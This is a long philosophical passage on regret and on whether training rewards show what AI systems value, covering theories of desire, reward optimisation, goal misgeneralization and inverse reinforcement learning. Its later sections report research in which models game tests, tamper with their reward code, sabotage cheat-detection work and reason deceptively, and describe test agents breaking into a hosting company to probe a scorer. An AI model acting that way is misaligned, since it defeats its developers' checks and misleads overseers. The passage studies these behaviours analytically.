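Ruth regrets leaving the school. If she had stayed, she might have come to regret never trying anything else. Gilovich and Medvec (1995), in *The Experience of Regret*, argue that regret over actions and regret over failures to act change differently with time. In a telephone survey of 60 adults, 75% said that what they regretted most in life was something they had not done. Another group compared their greatest regret over an action with their greatest regret over a failure to act. When they considered the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but when they considered their whole lives, 84% regretted the failure to act more.

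Yeung and Feldman (2022) repeated four of the original studies with 988 Americans and found the same pattern, though weaker, in three of them.

One explanation is that people can often do something about an action that turned out badly. Ruth can apply for teaching jobs, or take comfort from what she has learned at the company. A missed chance is harder to make up for, and the fears that once seemed good reasons not to take it are hard to recall. People can also go on imagining greater benefits, since they never find out what would have happened.

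White takes the late heartbreak of Mr Stevens, the butler, as a discovery of what he had cared about all along. That may be right, but many people come to regret chances they did not take, including some they were right to refuse. His late, deep regret is therefore not much evidence for White's reading.

### When a feeling deserves weight

The experiments suggest some provisional conditions for taking a feeling seriously as evidence. These conditions are an inference, and none of the researchers tested them together or on decisions as large as Ruth's.

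A person's feeling deserves more weight when it responds to something she is living with than when it is a judgement about how she decided or about a life she has only imagined. Outcome bias and hindsight bias affect the judgement "I should have known", but they give her little reason to doubt that the laboratory is dull.

She also has more reason to trust a feeling she did not expect, because an expected one may just reflect the judgement she is trying to check, as the bus driver's comfort did. Surprise alone proves little, though, as the example of the student embarrassed by his own question shows.

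A feeling about an outcome is easier to trust if it lasts and returns in different circumstances. Ruth's boredom would mean more if it continued after she changed projects and managers. Regret over a missed chance is an exception, since it can last for decades without the person ever finding out what she missed.

Finally, the choice itself should not have produced the feeling. People tend to like what they have chosen and to excuse themselves when a choice goes badly. Ruth's boredom goes against both tendencies, so it is better evidence than her gladness would be if she stayed. If she is glad after five years, she could ask herself how she feels about the parts of the job that somebody else assigned her. If she enjoys those too, her gladness probably isn't just loyalty to her decision.

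She would find all this easier if, before she left the school, she had written down how likely she thought the work was to bore her. Fischhoff and Beyth could tell that people had misremembered their predictions about Nixon only because the two researchers had kept the original answers.

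## Whether the reward used in training shows what a system values

Developers who train a language model can record every prompt, answer and reward, along with the rule that produced the rewards. This is a much fuller record than Fischhoff and Beyth kept, and nobody has one like it of how Ruth came to love teaching. According to one philosophical theory of desire, a creature desires whatever drives its reward learning, which suggests that the training record should show what the finished model wants. Others expect a trained system to pursue reward itself, but Turner doubts this.

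### One step of training

Suppose a robot can either put a piece of rubbish in the bin or leave it on the floor. Its policy gives each action a score and turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

probability of binning = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score for binning minus the score for leaving.

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The robot happens to put the rubbish in the bin, and its supervisor gives it a reward of 1. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly from reward, then raises the score of the action the robot took by

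learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of that action)

and, when there are only two actions, lowers the other score by the same amount. With a learning rate of 1, the score for binning rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the score for leaving falls by 0.5. The difference is now 1, so the probability of binning is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. If the robot bins the next piece too and earns another 1, the probability rises to about 82%. A first reward of 0 would have left it at 50%, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 27%.

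The calculation uses the action, its probability and the reward, but not the robot's reason for acting. One robot might bin rubbish because it tends to clear floors, another because it is drawn to bins, and a third because it expects the supervisor to press the reward button. If each starts with a 50% probability of binning the rubbish, the reward raises that probability to 73% for all three.

The new probability doesn't even show that the supervisor preferred binning. Suppose leaving the rubbish would also have earned 1. The robot still moves to 73%, simply because it tried the bin first. (Developers can reduce this effect by subtracting an average reward, so that only better-than-usual results strengthen an action.)

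In a large network, actions don't have separate scores that training can adjust one at a time. Each score depends on many features of the situation, and the update strengthens the ones that were active. In a video game, for example, the score for moving forward might be the sum of two parts, one from seeing a coin and one from seeing the end of the level. Both parts start at 0, and the score for standing still is always 0. If the coin is always at the end, one reward of 1 raises each part to 0.5. The player is then 73% likely to move forward when it sees both, and 62% likely when it sees either one alone. If the network already responds twice as strongly to the end of the level as to the coin, the same reward makes it 88% likely to move towards the end alone, but still only 62% likely to move towards the coin alone. The developers may have meant to reward only getting the coin, but what the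 network learned also depended on how strongly it already responded to each feature.

### Desire as whatever drives learning

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. He argues from neuroscience that the brain's dopamine system produces a learning signal and is a common cause of the actions, pleasures and patterns of attention that people associate with desire. He concludes that desire is the learning mechanism, and that the actions and feelings are its usual effects.

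The theory handles some cases that are difficult for rival theories. A mother may be readier to act for her child when she is wide awake than when she is sleepy, but she doesn't seem to want the child's welfare any less when she is sleepy. This is hard to explain if a desire is just a disposition to act. Schroeder can say that the desire stays the same while its effects vary. He can also allow for desires that no action could serve, such as wanting a committee to decide in your favour whatever you do. But his theory also implies that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them, missing them or ever doing anything to bring one about, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hard to swallow.

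Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly later developed the theory together. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, accepts their general approach but thinks they chose the wrong part of the reward system. The system tracks both the reward it expects and the reward it receives, and learns from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part that registers received reward. In Pober's example, Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one as an adult and his mouth waters, but he finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, Homer did not want the bar. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that he wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it, but Pober finds it more natural to say that he wanted the bar.

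Pober's better argument is that a desire has to move someone before they get what they want. In an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys earned apple juice by pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. At first their dopamine neurons responded when the juice arrived, but once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons responded to the light. Pober concludes that to desire something is for one's reward system to expect it to be rewarding.

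Even if one of these theories is right about people, a person's reward function would reveal only some of what she values. Butlin suggests in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that it describes her most fundamental values, such as food, sex and some kinds of company. She has to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends, and what she learns depends on her circumstances. A complete account of Ruth's innate rewards would therefore leave out her love of teaching chemistry. Butlin also notes that people may have several learning systems with different reward functions, or none that fits the theory. De Font-Reaulx (2026) writes in *Evidentialism about Reward* that it is still an open question what, if anything, a reward function corresponds to in human beings.

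Language models are a harder case for Schroeder's theory because their reward usually comes from outside the model. One could say that Olmo 3 and the program that checked its answers together desired right answers, but developers release the model without that program. The released model's parameters are fixed, and nothing it encounters produces a learning signal. On Schroeder's theory, it therefore seems to desire nothing, whatever rewards it received during training.

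If an injury stopped Ruth from learning by reward, but she still looked for her friends and was happy to see them, few people would say she had stopped wanting their company. Pober's version fits fixed systems somewhat better, because some game-playing programs store estimates of future reward and keep using them after training. But his full definition also requires a standing readiness to produce learning signals, which a fixed program lacks.

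### Goals that come from a history of learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, avoids this problem by looking at where a system's behaviour came from. He compares AlexNet, which learned to label photographs by checking its answers against the correct labels, with DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the screen and changes in the score. AlexNet's answers don't affect which photograph comes next, but each of DQN's moves affects what it sees and can do afterwards.

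DQN therefore has to learn that a move can be worth making even if it earns nothing immediately. It estimates how much reward will follow each move, and corrects the estimate by the temporal difference error:

reward now + discount × estimated value of the best next move − current estimate

Suppose a move earns no points, the current estimate for it is 2, the discount is 0.9, and the best move in the new position has an estimated value of 10. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so DQN raises its estimate. In this way, DQN credits moves for the later points they make possible.

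Butlin considers a system an agent with goals if its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to this kind of instrumental value. By this standard, AlexNet is not an agent, and neither is a program that learned to copy all of DQN's moves from labelled examples. DQN is still an agent after its developers stop training it, because its moves still result from its earlier learning. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that systems that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

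This gives a clear answer about what happens when training stops, but it uses "goal" in a special sense. Butlin compares goals to biological functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when the heart is failing. Likewise, a system's goal sets a standard that its outputs may not meet. Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. So a program trained to collect coins could, in his sense, have a goal that requires collecting them even if it runs past every coin it sees. Someone who knows the reward knows what would count as success for the program, but can't be sure what it will do in a new place.

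Having goals does not amount to having desires, either. The course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe a later paper in which Butlin uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across but sees nothing good about doing so. According to the slides, Butlin thinks desires must play a part in practical reasoning and must come from processes that tend to make a creature's desires fit together. For example, frustration can lead a person to give up one of two conflicting aims. Reward training might do something similar, but a list of rewards would not show whether it had.

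### Systems that pursue reward

Some systems choose actions for the sake of reward. Butlin describes an algorithm called R-Max, which keeps a table of the reward it expects in each state and another of where each action leads. It calculates several steps ahead and picks the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. If someone changed the numbers in the reward table, R-Max would choose differently. Language models such as Olmo 3 have no such table, so if one pursues reward, it must have learned to do so in training.

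Training might encourage a model to ask what the grader will give credit for, because this habit could help with almost all of the many kinds of task that developers train language models on. Knowing how to balance a chemical equation, by contrast, doesn't help with writing a sonnet. Training would then strengthen the habit on every task, but each specialised skill on only a few.

To see how this could work, suppose a model thinks about the grader in 1% of its answers, and these answers earn an average reward of 0.6, against 0.4 for the rest. Suppose also that the habit has a single score, as moving forward did in the coin game, and that what the model learns on one task carries over fully to the next. With a learning rate of 1, each task raises the score on average by p × (1 − p) × 0.2, where p is the current share of answers that show the habit. The increase is about 0.002 at the start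 and grows as the habit spreads. The share would reach half after about 540 tasks, or about 5,060 if it started at 0.1%. A habit that helped with only one task in a hundred would take a hundred times as long to spread as one that helped with all of them.

These figures are invented, and the advantage may disappear as the model gets better at the tasks themselves. If thinking about the grader stops helping, the habit will stop spreading. But the calculation shows why it matters how varied the tasks are and whether the model thought about reward at all before this training began. Language models have usually been trained on a good deal of text about AI systems and reward. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reported reasoning about reward that had emerged in training without anyone asking for it.

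Such reasoning is hard to interpret. A model that writes "this should get a high reward" might want reward for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes it expects developers to make if it scores low. It might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AI systems think. All of these could produce the same answer and earn the same reward.

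### Reward as a cause of dispositions

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would rather have its reward button pressed than have a clean floor. Turner does not expect policy-gradient training to produce such a system by default.

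Turner objects to the usual argument that training should produce a system that wants reward because it selects for reward. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced people who want to pass on their genes, because it selected for passing on genes, yet people use contraception. Selection for reward is also equally strong selection for anything that always goes with reward. If a robot earns reward only when it reaches a red object, training selects for robots that go to red objects as strongly as it selects for robots that get reward.

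People also point to mathematical results showing that some learning methods must eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner notes that if these results applied to people, anyone who would find a drug extremely rewarding would end up travelling across the world to take it. The results assume that the learner tries everything often enough, but a person can avoid trying the drug. A robot that already tends to clear floors may also avoid pressing its own button, because it can foresee that doing so would turn it into a robot that no longer clears floors.

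Turner's reply to the selection argument is sound, but it shows only that a system trained on reward need not pursue reward. The argument about the button also depends on the robot acquiring its concern for floors before it learns what the button does. For a language model, the order may be reversed. Turner accepted this in 2025, saying he had not realised in 2022 that language models could think about reward from the start of this training, and that training might then reinforce those thoughts.

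People also disagree about how far his claim extends. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a discussion forum, mentions that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Part of this disagreement may be verbal, since designers write training algorithms to increase reward, while Turner is talking about the policies those algorithms produce. Turner has also limited his argument to methods like the one that trained the robot above, so it doesn't cover R-Max.

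### Coins, keys and chests

The views are easier to tell apart when something that always went with reward in training stops doing so. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes such a case in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of each level and earns its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the trained players ran and jumped as skilfully as before but often went past it to the end of the level. They made this mistake much less often when the researchers had placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels.

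These players had kept their abilities, but they weren't pursuing reward, since they ran past it. They had learned to go where the coin used to be. Turner's account leads us to expect this, and the two-part score above would produce it if the end of the level was easier to detect than the coin. The layout of the training levels is a better guide to where the players would run than the reward is, though Butlin could still say that their goal was reward and that they were failing to achieve it.

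The same researchers also rewarded players for opening chests, which required keys. In training, there were plenty of chests and few keys, so picking up every key led to more reward. When the researchers tested the players with plenty of keys and few chests, the players kept collecting keys they had no use for. They had learned to collect keys because keys led to reward in training. A person who saves for a flat and then can't stop saving after buying it has changed in a similar way, though we need not suppose that the players wanted anything in the full sense.

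Neither result shows exactly what the players had learned instead. A player that always runs right and one that looks for the wall at the end will behave identically in most levels. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has the same problem. The experiments also used small networks that had no representation of rewards or graders, so they provide little evidence about whether a language model would come to pursue reward.

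### The same conduct under different descriptions

Language models find ways of earning reward that their developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that has to write a program may make the tests report success when the program doesn't work. This looks like choosing reward over the task, so a model that reliably did it would seem to fit Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. He would not accept that description because, in his view, finding an unintended way to pass the tests is different from caring about the number that the training process assigns.

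One way to test whether a model values reward itself is to let it change the reward directly. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on tasks that it could cheat on, then gave it access to a copy of the code for its own reward. It changed the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for his view. The result is fair evidence that this model had no strong general wish for reward, but some models with such a wish might hold back for fear of discovery, and this model did occasionally tamper with the code although nobody had trained it to.

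*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reward on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model was cheating regularly, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing programming tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning was deceptive about half the time.

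They then repeated the training with a line in the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks where it could, and was still rewarded for it, but its bad behaviour elsewhere was 75% to 90% lower. The scoring rule was the same in both runs and the rewarded conduct was mostly the same, but in the second run the model had permission to cheat.

The technique is called inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated it without any reward. They trained a model on example answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, with a prompt saying that the assistant always speaks Spanish. When they removed the prompt, the model wrote in English, but still in capitals.

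Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, attribute this to how much the model still has to learn. If the prompt already makes a trait likely, the model can produce the trait without changing much, so it shows less of the trait once the prompt is removed. The robot's update works the same way. A reward of 1 raised the probability of binning from 50% to 73%, but if an instruction had already made it 95%, the same reward would have raised it only to about 95.5%.

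They tested the technique on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Using data published by Olmo 3's developers, they altered 5% of the example answers and added preference pairs for another 5% of prompts so that the chosen answers showed an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence or excessive cheerfulness. These changes gave the trained model the trait. Prompting the model to show the trait during the preference stage substantially reduced it afterwards, though the effect varied by trait. Bhalla and colleagues had similar success when they subtracted a measure of the trait from the reward. Removing individual words and phrases was less reliable for traits that run through a whole answer.

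Their explanation fits the Spanish example better than it fits the Anthropic experiment, where the model learned to cheat almost every time even with permission. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. When it cheated against its developers' wishes, training strengthened all of these associations, but when it had permission, cheating was just a way of following instructions. Similarly, a person who bluffs at poker does not usually become a liar at work, because bluffing is part of the game.

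This is hard to reconcile with the view that the scoring rule alone reveals what a model values. An observer who saw only the rewards from the two versions could not have predicted the difference. Seeing the prompts would have helped, but the observer would also have needed to know what the model already associated with cheating. The percentages may not carry over to other models, because the researchers had made cheating more likely than usual by telling the model how to do it, and their tests measured particular kinds of bad conduct.

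### Working out motives afterwards

Outside an experiment, people often have to guess at a system's aims from one episode. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

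If METR is right, the agents paid close attention to how someone would judge them, as one would expect of systems that pursue reward. But a system that wants to complete the task might also study the scorer if it isn't sure what counts as completing it. The agents' training rewards might make one explanation more likely but could not settle the question, since both kinds of system could have earned them. It would be more informative to see what the agents did when they could satisfy the scorer only by leaving the task undone.

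## Working back from behaviour to a reward function

An observer with no record of a system's training can still watch what the system does. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the system's policy and its environment, and looks for reward functions that would make the policy reasonable. The environment consists of the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the chance that an action leads to each next situation. Ng and Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They suggested that machines might learn skills this way from demonstrations, and that scientists might use it to find out what a natural system is maximising.

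Inferring a reward function from behaviour is appealing for trained systems because an observer is trying to find what the system pursues now, which may differ from what its developers rewarded. With the CoinRun players, for example, an observer would hope to find a reward for reaching the end of the level, not for getting the coin. But many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and a few fit any behaviour.

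### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Suppose the observer assumes that the agent is optimal, meaning that its policy earns as much reward as possible in the long run. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ, such as 0.9. Ng and Russell proved that a policy is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each state (each possible situation), and I is the identity matrix. P_π gives the probabilities of moving from each state to every other under the observed policy, and P_a gives the same probabilities if the agent takes action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent expects from each state if it follows its policy. The inequality therefore requires that in every state, the policy's action leads on average to a next state at least as good as the one action a would lead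 to.

If the reward is 1 in every state and the discount is 0.9, the agent can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from any state, whatever it does. The left side of the inequality is then zero for every action, so every policy is optimal. A robot that tidies the house and one that spins in circles are both doing as well as possible. A reward of 0 everywhere has the same effect, as Ng and Russell noted. Watching the robot for longer can't rule out a constant reward, because it will also fit whatever the robot does next.

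Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from two others. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding 3 to each, doesn't change how the agent behaves in any possible environment. The second arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but not in others. In their example, an agent in a grid of squares always takes the shortest path to a square called x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through y whenever it lies on a shortest path.

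Ng and Russell responded by adding a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit. It favours those under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and it penalises large rewards. The penalty tends to produce explanations with few rewarding states, so an observer who used the rule on the grid would probably conclude that only x matters. The agent's behaviour doesn't support that conclusion over the alternative, though it might be a sensible guess.

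### What optimal and noisy agents reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) measures how much uncertainty about a reward function remains even with unlimited data. A reward function is partially identifiable when several functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. The paper measures this uncertainty by identifying which changes to the reward function would leave the data the same.

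One such change is potential shaping, which earlier work had already shown to leave optimal behaviour the same. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), with 0 for states that end the task, and turns the reward R for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot carries rubbish from the door through the hall to the bin, and earns 10 when it arrives. With a discount of 0.9, the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to a robot at the door. Now add shaping, with Φ equal to 4 in the hall and 0 elsewhere. Entering the hall from the door earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and going on to the bin earns 10 − 4 = 6, so the trip is still worth 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9. The robot gains nothing by going in and out of the hall, because stepping back to the door earns −4, and 3.6 − 0.9 × 4 = 0, though someone who read only the second reward function might think the robot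 liked being there. In general, after discounting, an agent loses on leaving a state whatever shaping gave it for arriving there, so shaping changes the value of all routes from the same starting point by the same amount.

Another change is to redistribute reward over next states. If an action can lead to several results, the observer can raise the reward for one and lower it for another, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Formally, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ only by redistribution if, for every state and action,

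E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)]

where E is the average over the next states s′, weighted by how likely each one is.

What an observer can recover also depends on how the agent chooses. A Boltzmann agent usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, and it errs more often when the difference is small. Its probability of taking action a is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward it can expect if it takes a and then acts as well as possible, and β measures how strongly it favours better actions. If β is 1 and the agent picks one of two actions 73% of the time, that action's Q is 1 higher than the other's; at 88%, it is 2 higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β and the whole policy can recover the reward function only up to potential shaping and redistribution.

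An optimal agent's choices show which actions are best but not by how much, because the agent chooses an action worth 9 over one worth 8.99 as reliably as over one worth 5. An observer therefore cannot distinguish between reward functions that make the same actions best, even if the agent takes each of the tied best actions some of the time. An observer who sees only the agent's routes learns even less, because an optimal agent may never enter large parts of its environment, and the routes put almost no constraint on the rewards there.

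Random mistakes can therefore be useful to an observer, including when people judge which of two stretches of behaviour is better. According to Skalse and colleagues, a judge who makes Boltzmann errors reveals how far apart the two are, while a perfect judge reveals only their order. This advantage disappears if the errors follow some other pattern or the observer has the wrong β. For example, a 73% preference implies a difference of 1 if β is 1, but a difference of 2 if β is 0.5.

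Much of this uncertainty is harmless if the observer only wants to build a second robot for the same house, because any reward function that differs from the true one only by shaping and redistribution would train it equally well. The uncertainty matters if someone changes the house, because some of these reward functions may then train the robot to behave differently.

### A button that pays half the time

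Suppose an agent can press a button that gives a prize half the time and a blank otherwise. One reward function assigns 10 to the prize and 0 to the blank, and another assigns 5 to each. Under both, a press is worth 5 on average, so the agent should press when the safe alternative is worth less than 5 and refuse when it is worth more. A noisy agent would also behave the same under both functions. With β at 1 and a safe alternative worth 7, it would press about 12% of the time.

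Suppose an engineer raises the chance of a prize to 90%, and the safe option is still worth 7. Under the first function, a press is now worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so an optimal agent will press. Under the second, a press is still worth 5, so the agent will take the safe option. The observer could not have learned which would happen by watching the original button, however long they watched.

Any other pair of rewards that adds up to 10 also fits the behaviour at 50%. If the reward is 123.75 for the prize and −113.75 for a blank, the average reward for a press is 5 at the old odds and 100 at the new ones. If the rewards are −126.25 and 136.25, the average is 5 at the old odds and −100 at the new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that wherever the chances of the next state differ between two environments, redistribution can give the average reward in the new environment any value.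 The proof requires that the reward can depend on the next state, which is natural if the agent may care about what comes out of the button and not just about pressing it.

An observer would probably, and reasonably, dismiss the idea that a blank is worth 136.25. If every reward must lie between 0 and 10, a press at the new odds is worth between 1 and 9. But the limit on rewards is an assumption about the agent, and watching the button at 50% provides no support for it.

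### Wants and mistakes

So far, the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. Now suppose the observer doesn't know this, and the agent faces the 90% button and takes the safe option. The agent may not care whether it gets the prize, or it may want the prize very much but wrongly believe that the chance is 60%, and so expect only 6 from pressing. The observer can't tell which from this choice.

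*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that every policy is compatible with every reward function. The paper divides an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy still can't tell which pair produced it, because for any reward function there is some planner that would turn it into that policy. In the simplest case, the planner ignores the reward function and just produces the observed policy.

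Scientists often have many theories that fit their data, and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that would help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three very simple explanations fit any policy:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner just follows the policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and its planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
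- The agent gets −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 otherwise, and its planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program that can produce the policy needs only a few extra lines to produce any of these explanations, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be in any reasonable programming language. The second implies that the agent never makes a mistake. In a talk, Armstrong gives "humans are fully rational" as typical of the simplest explanations of human behaviour.

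Even if an observer excluded these three by name, the reverse of whatever explanation seemed right would still fit the behaviour. Suppose the observer thinks that the agent wants prizes and pursues them fairly well. The observer could reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given, and the explanation would predict exactly the same behaviour. In this version, the agent hates prizes but wins them because it plans so badly. The two explanations differ in length by no more than a few symbols, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either.

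Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of human wants and mistakes would be much more complex than the three degenerate ones. Their main argument is that such an account would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of this effect for each person and product. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour.

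These arguments show that a reasonable account is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the account might still be the shortest way to produce it. If people do have wants and pursue them imperfectly, a program that described the wants and the imperfect pursuit might be shorter than one that listed every action. The three degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they would have to include it to produce the policy. The conjecture may therefore be false. But the proof about reversed wants doesn't depend on it, and a reversed explanation is about the worst one an observer could act on.

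People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and often agree about it. If Ruth stays at the drug company although she is miserable, her friends will suppose she dreads another move, not that she wants to be miserable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could learn them from behaviour alone.

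An observer can still predict behaviour in familiar conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state. The observer needs to separate the agent's wants from its mistakes only when trying to help it get what it wants, or when its mistakes may change. An agent that refuses to press the button because it has the odds wrong will start pressing once it learns them, while one that doesn't care about prizes won't. A more capable version of a system may therefore behave differently even if its rewards have not changed.

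### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make the observer's task easier by assuming that the agent acts on a model of cause and effect and always picks the action it expects to be best. They also assume that the agent is right about what each action leads to in its training environment, and that the observer can see how well each result serves the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then ask when the observer can rule out at least one action after conditions change.

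One of their examples is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients had good blood pressure. Among those, B always worked and A worked half the time. Now every patient will take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. It seems obvious that the AI will choose B.

It isn't certain, because the observer has never seen what the treatments do for the other 60% of patients once their blood pressure is good. The AI may believe that B will fail for all of them and that A will always work. It would then expect B to help 40% of patients and A to help 20% + 60% = 80%. Or it may believe the opposite, and expect B to help everyone and A only 20%. Both beliefs fit everything it has done. In a case like this one, where neither treatment affects blood pressure and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, their first theorem implies that the observer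 can rule out A exactly when

q × (success rate of B) > q × (success rate of A) + (1 − q)

where q is the share of patients who already had good blood pressure in training, and both success rates are for those patients. With success rates of 100% and 50%, q would have to be more than two-thirds. The full theorem also covers cases in which the AI has other information about the patient. In each case the condition is exact. If it fails for every pair of actions, the observer can't rule out any of them.

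Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range of beliefs it could have. But if the AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer can't rule anything out, however the AI behaved before. Some beliefs stay hidden even when conditions don't change. Bellot and colleagues count an AI as intending to be fair if it expects that a person would do just as well in a different group. If it expects someone to score 0.5, it could believe that changing the person's group would change the score by anything from −0.5 to 0.5, and its behaviour won't show which.

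It is a strong assumption that the observer can see what serves the agent, since that is often what the observer wants to find out. Bellot and colleagues relax it by supposing that the AI has learned to pursue its own version of health, which usually agrees with the official measure. Suppose that when a patient with good blood pressure is healthy by the official measure, there is at least a 90% chance that the patient is also healthy by the AI's version. B could then be worse than A by as much as 0.64 in the AI's estimation, compared with at most 0.4 when the observer could see the AI's goal directly. If the observer knows nothing about how the two versions are related, B could be worse by 1, the largest difference possible.

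### Choosing the environments

If watching an agent in one environment isn't enough, the observer can set up others. Amin and Singh show that, unless an optimal agent's rewards are constant, an observer who can arrange any environment can recover them to any desired precision, apart from the choice of units.

In their method, the observer first finds the best and worst states by putting the agent in one of two states and letting it stay or move to the other. With 64 states, a single environment can hold 32 such choices, and six rounds are enough to find the best state. Then, for each remaining state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best state, the value of its current state must lie 70% of the way from worst to best. By halving the range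 of possible values each time, the observer can locate every state's value to within about 1% in seven more environments.

The button works in the same way. An engineer could raise the chance of a prize until the agent stops taking the safe option worth 7. If the prize is worth 10 and a blank is worth 0, the agent will switch at 70%. If they are worth 8 and 2, it will switch at about 83%, and if both are worth 5, it will never switch.

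Few observers have this much control, so Amin and Singh also tested a more limited experimenter, who could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. They identified the rewards effectively by choosing each new maze based on how many reward functions it would eliminate.

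AI developers are better placed than most experimenters because they can put copies of the same system in as many test environments as they can build. They still need to know that the system pursues the same things in all of them, which is doubtful if it can tell when it is being tested. The method also requires the agent to act optimally. An agent that switches at 83% may value a prize at 8 and a blank at 2, or it may value them at 10 and 0 and treat an 83% chance as if it were 70%. Testing in more environments won't show which is true unless the observer knows something about the agent's mistakes.

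### Assuming a pattern of mistakes

Most inverse methods assume that the agent makes mistakes in a particular way, usually as a Boltzmann agent does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any such model will be wrong in some respect, except perhaps in very narrow domains. For example, people discount the future in ways that the standard models don't allow for, and many dislike risk.

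Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 from a prize and 0 from a blank. It knows that the old button gives a prize half the time, but believes that the new one does so 60% of the time when the true rate is 90%. It also makes Boltzmann errors, with β = 1. It expects 6 from the new button, so it presses about 27% of the time when the safe option is worth 7. An observer who assumes the agent knows the odds will conclude that a press at 90% is worth 6 to it, not 9. Since a press at the old odds is worth 5, the observer will infer that a prize is worth 6.25 and a blank 3.75. More data will only make the observer more confident in these figures.

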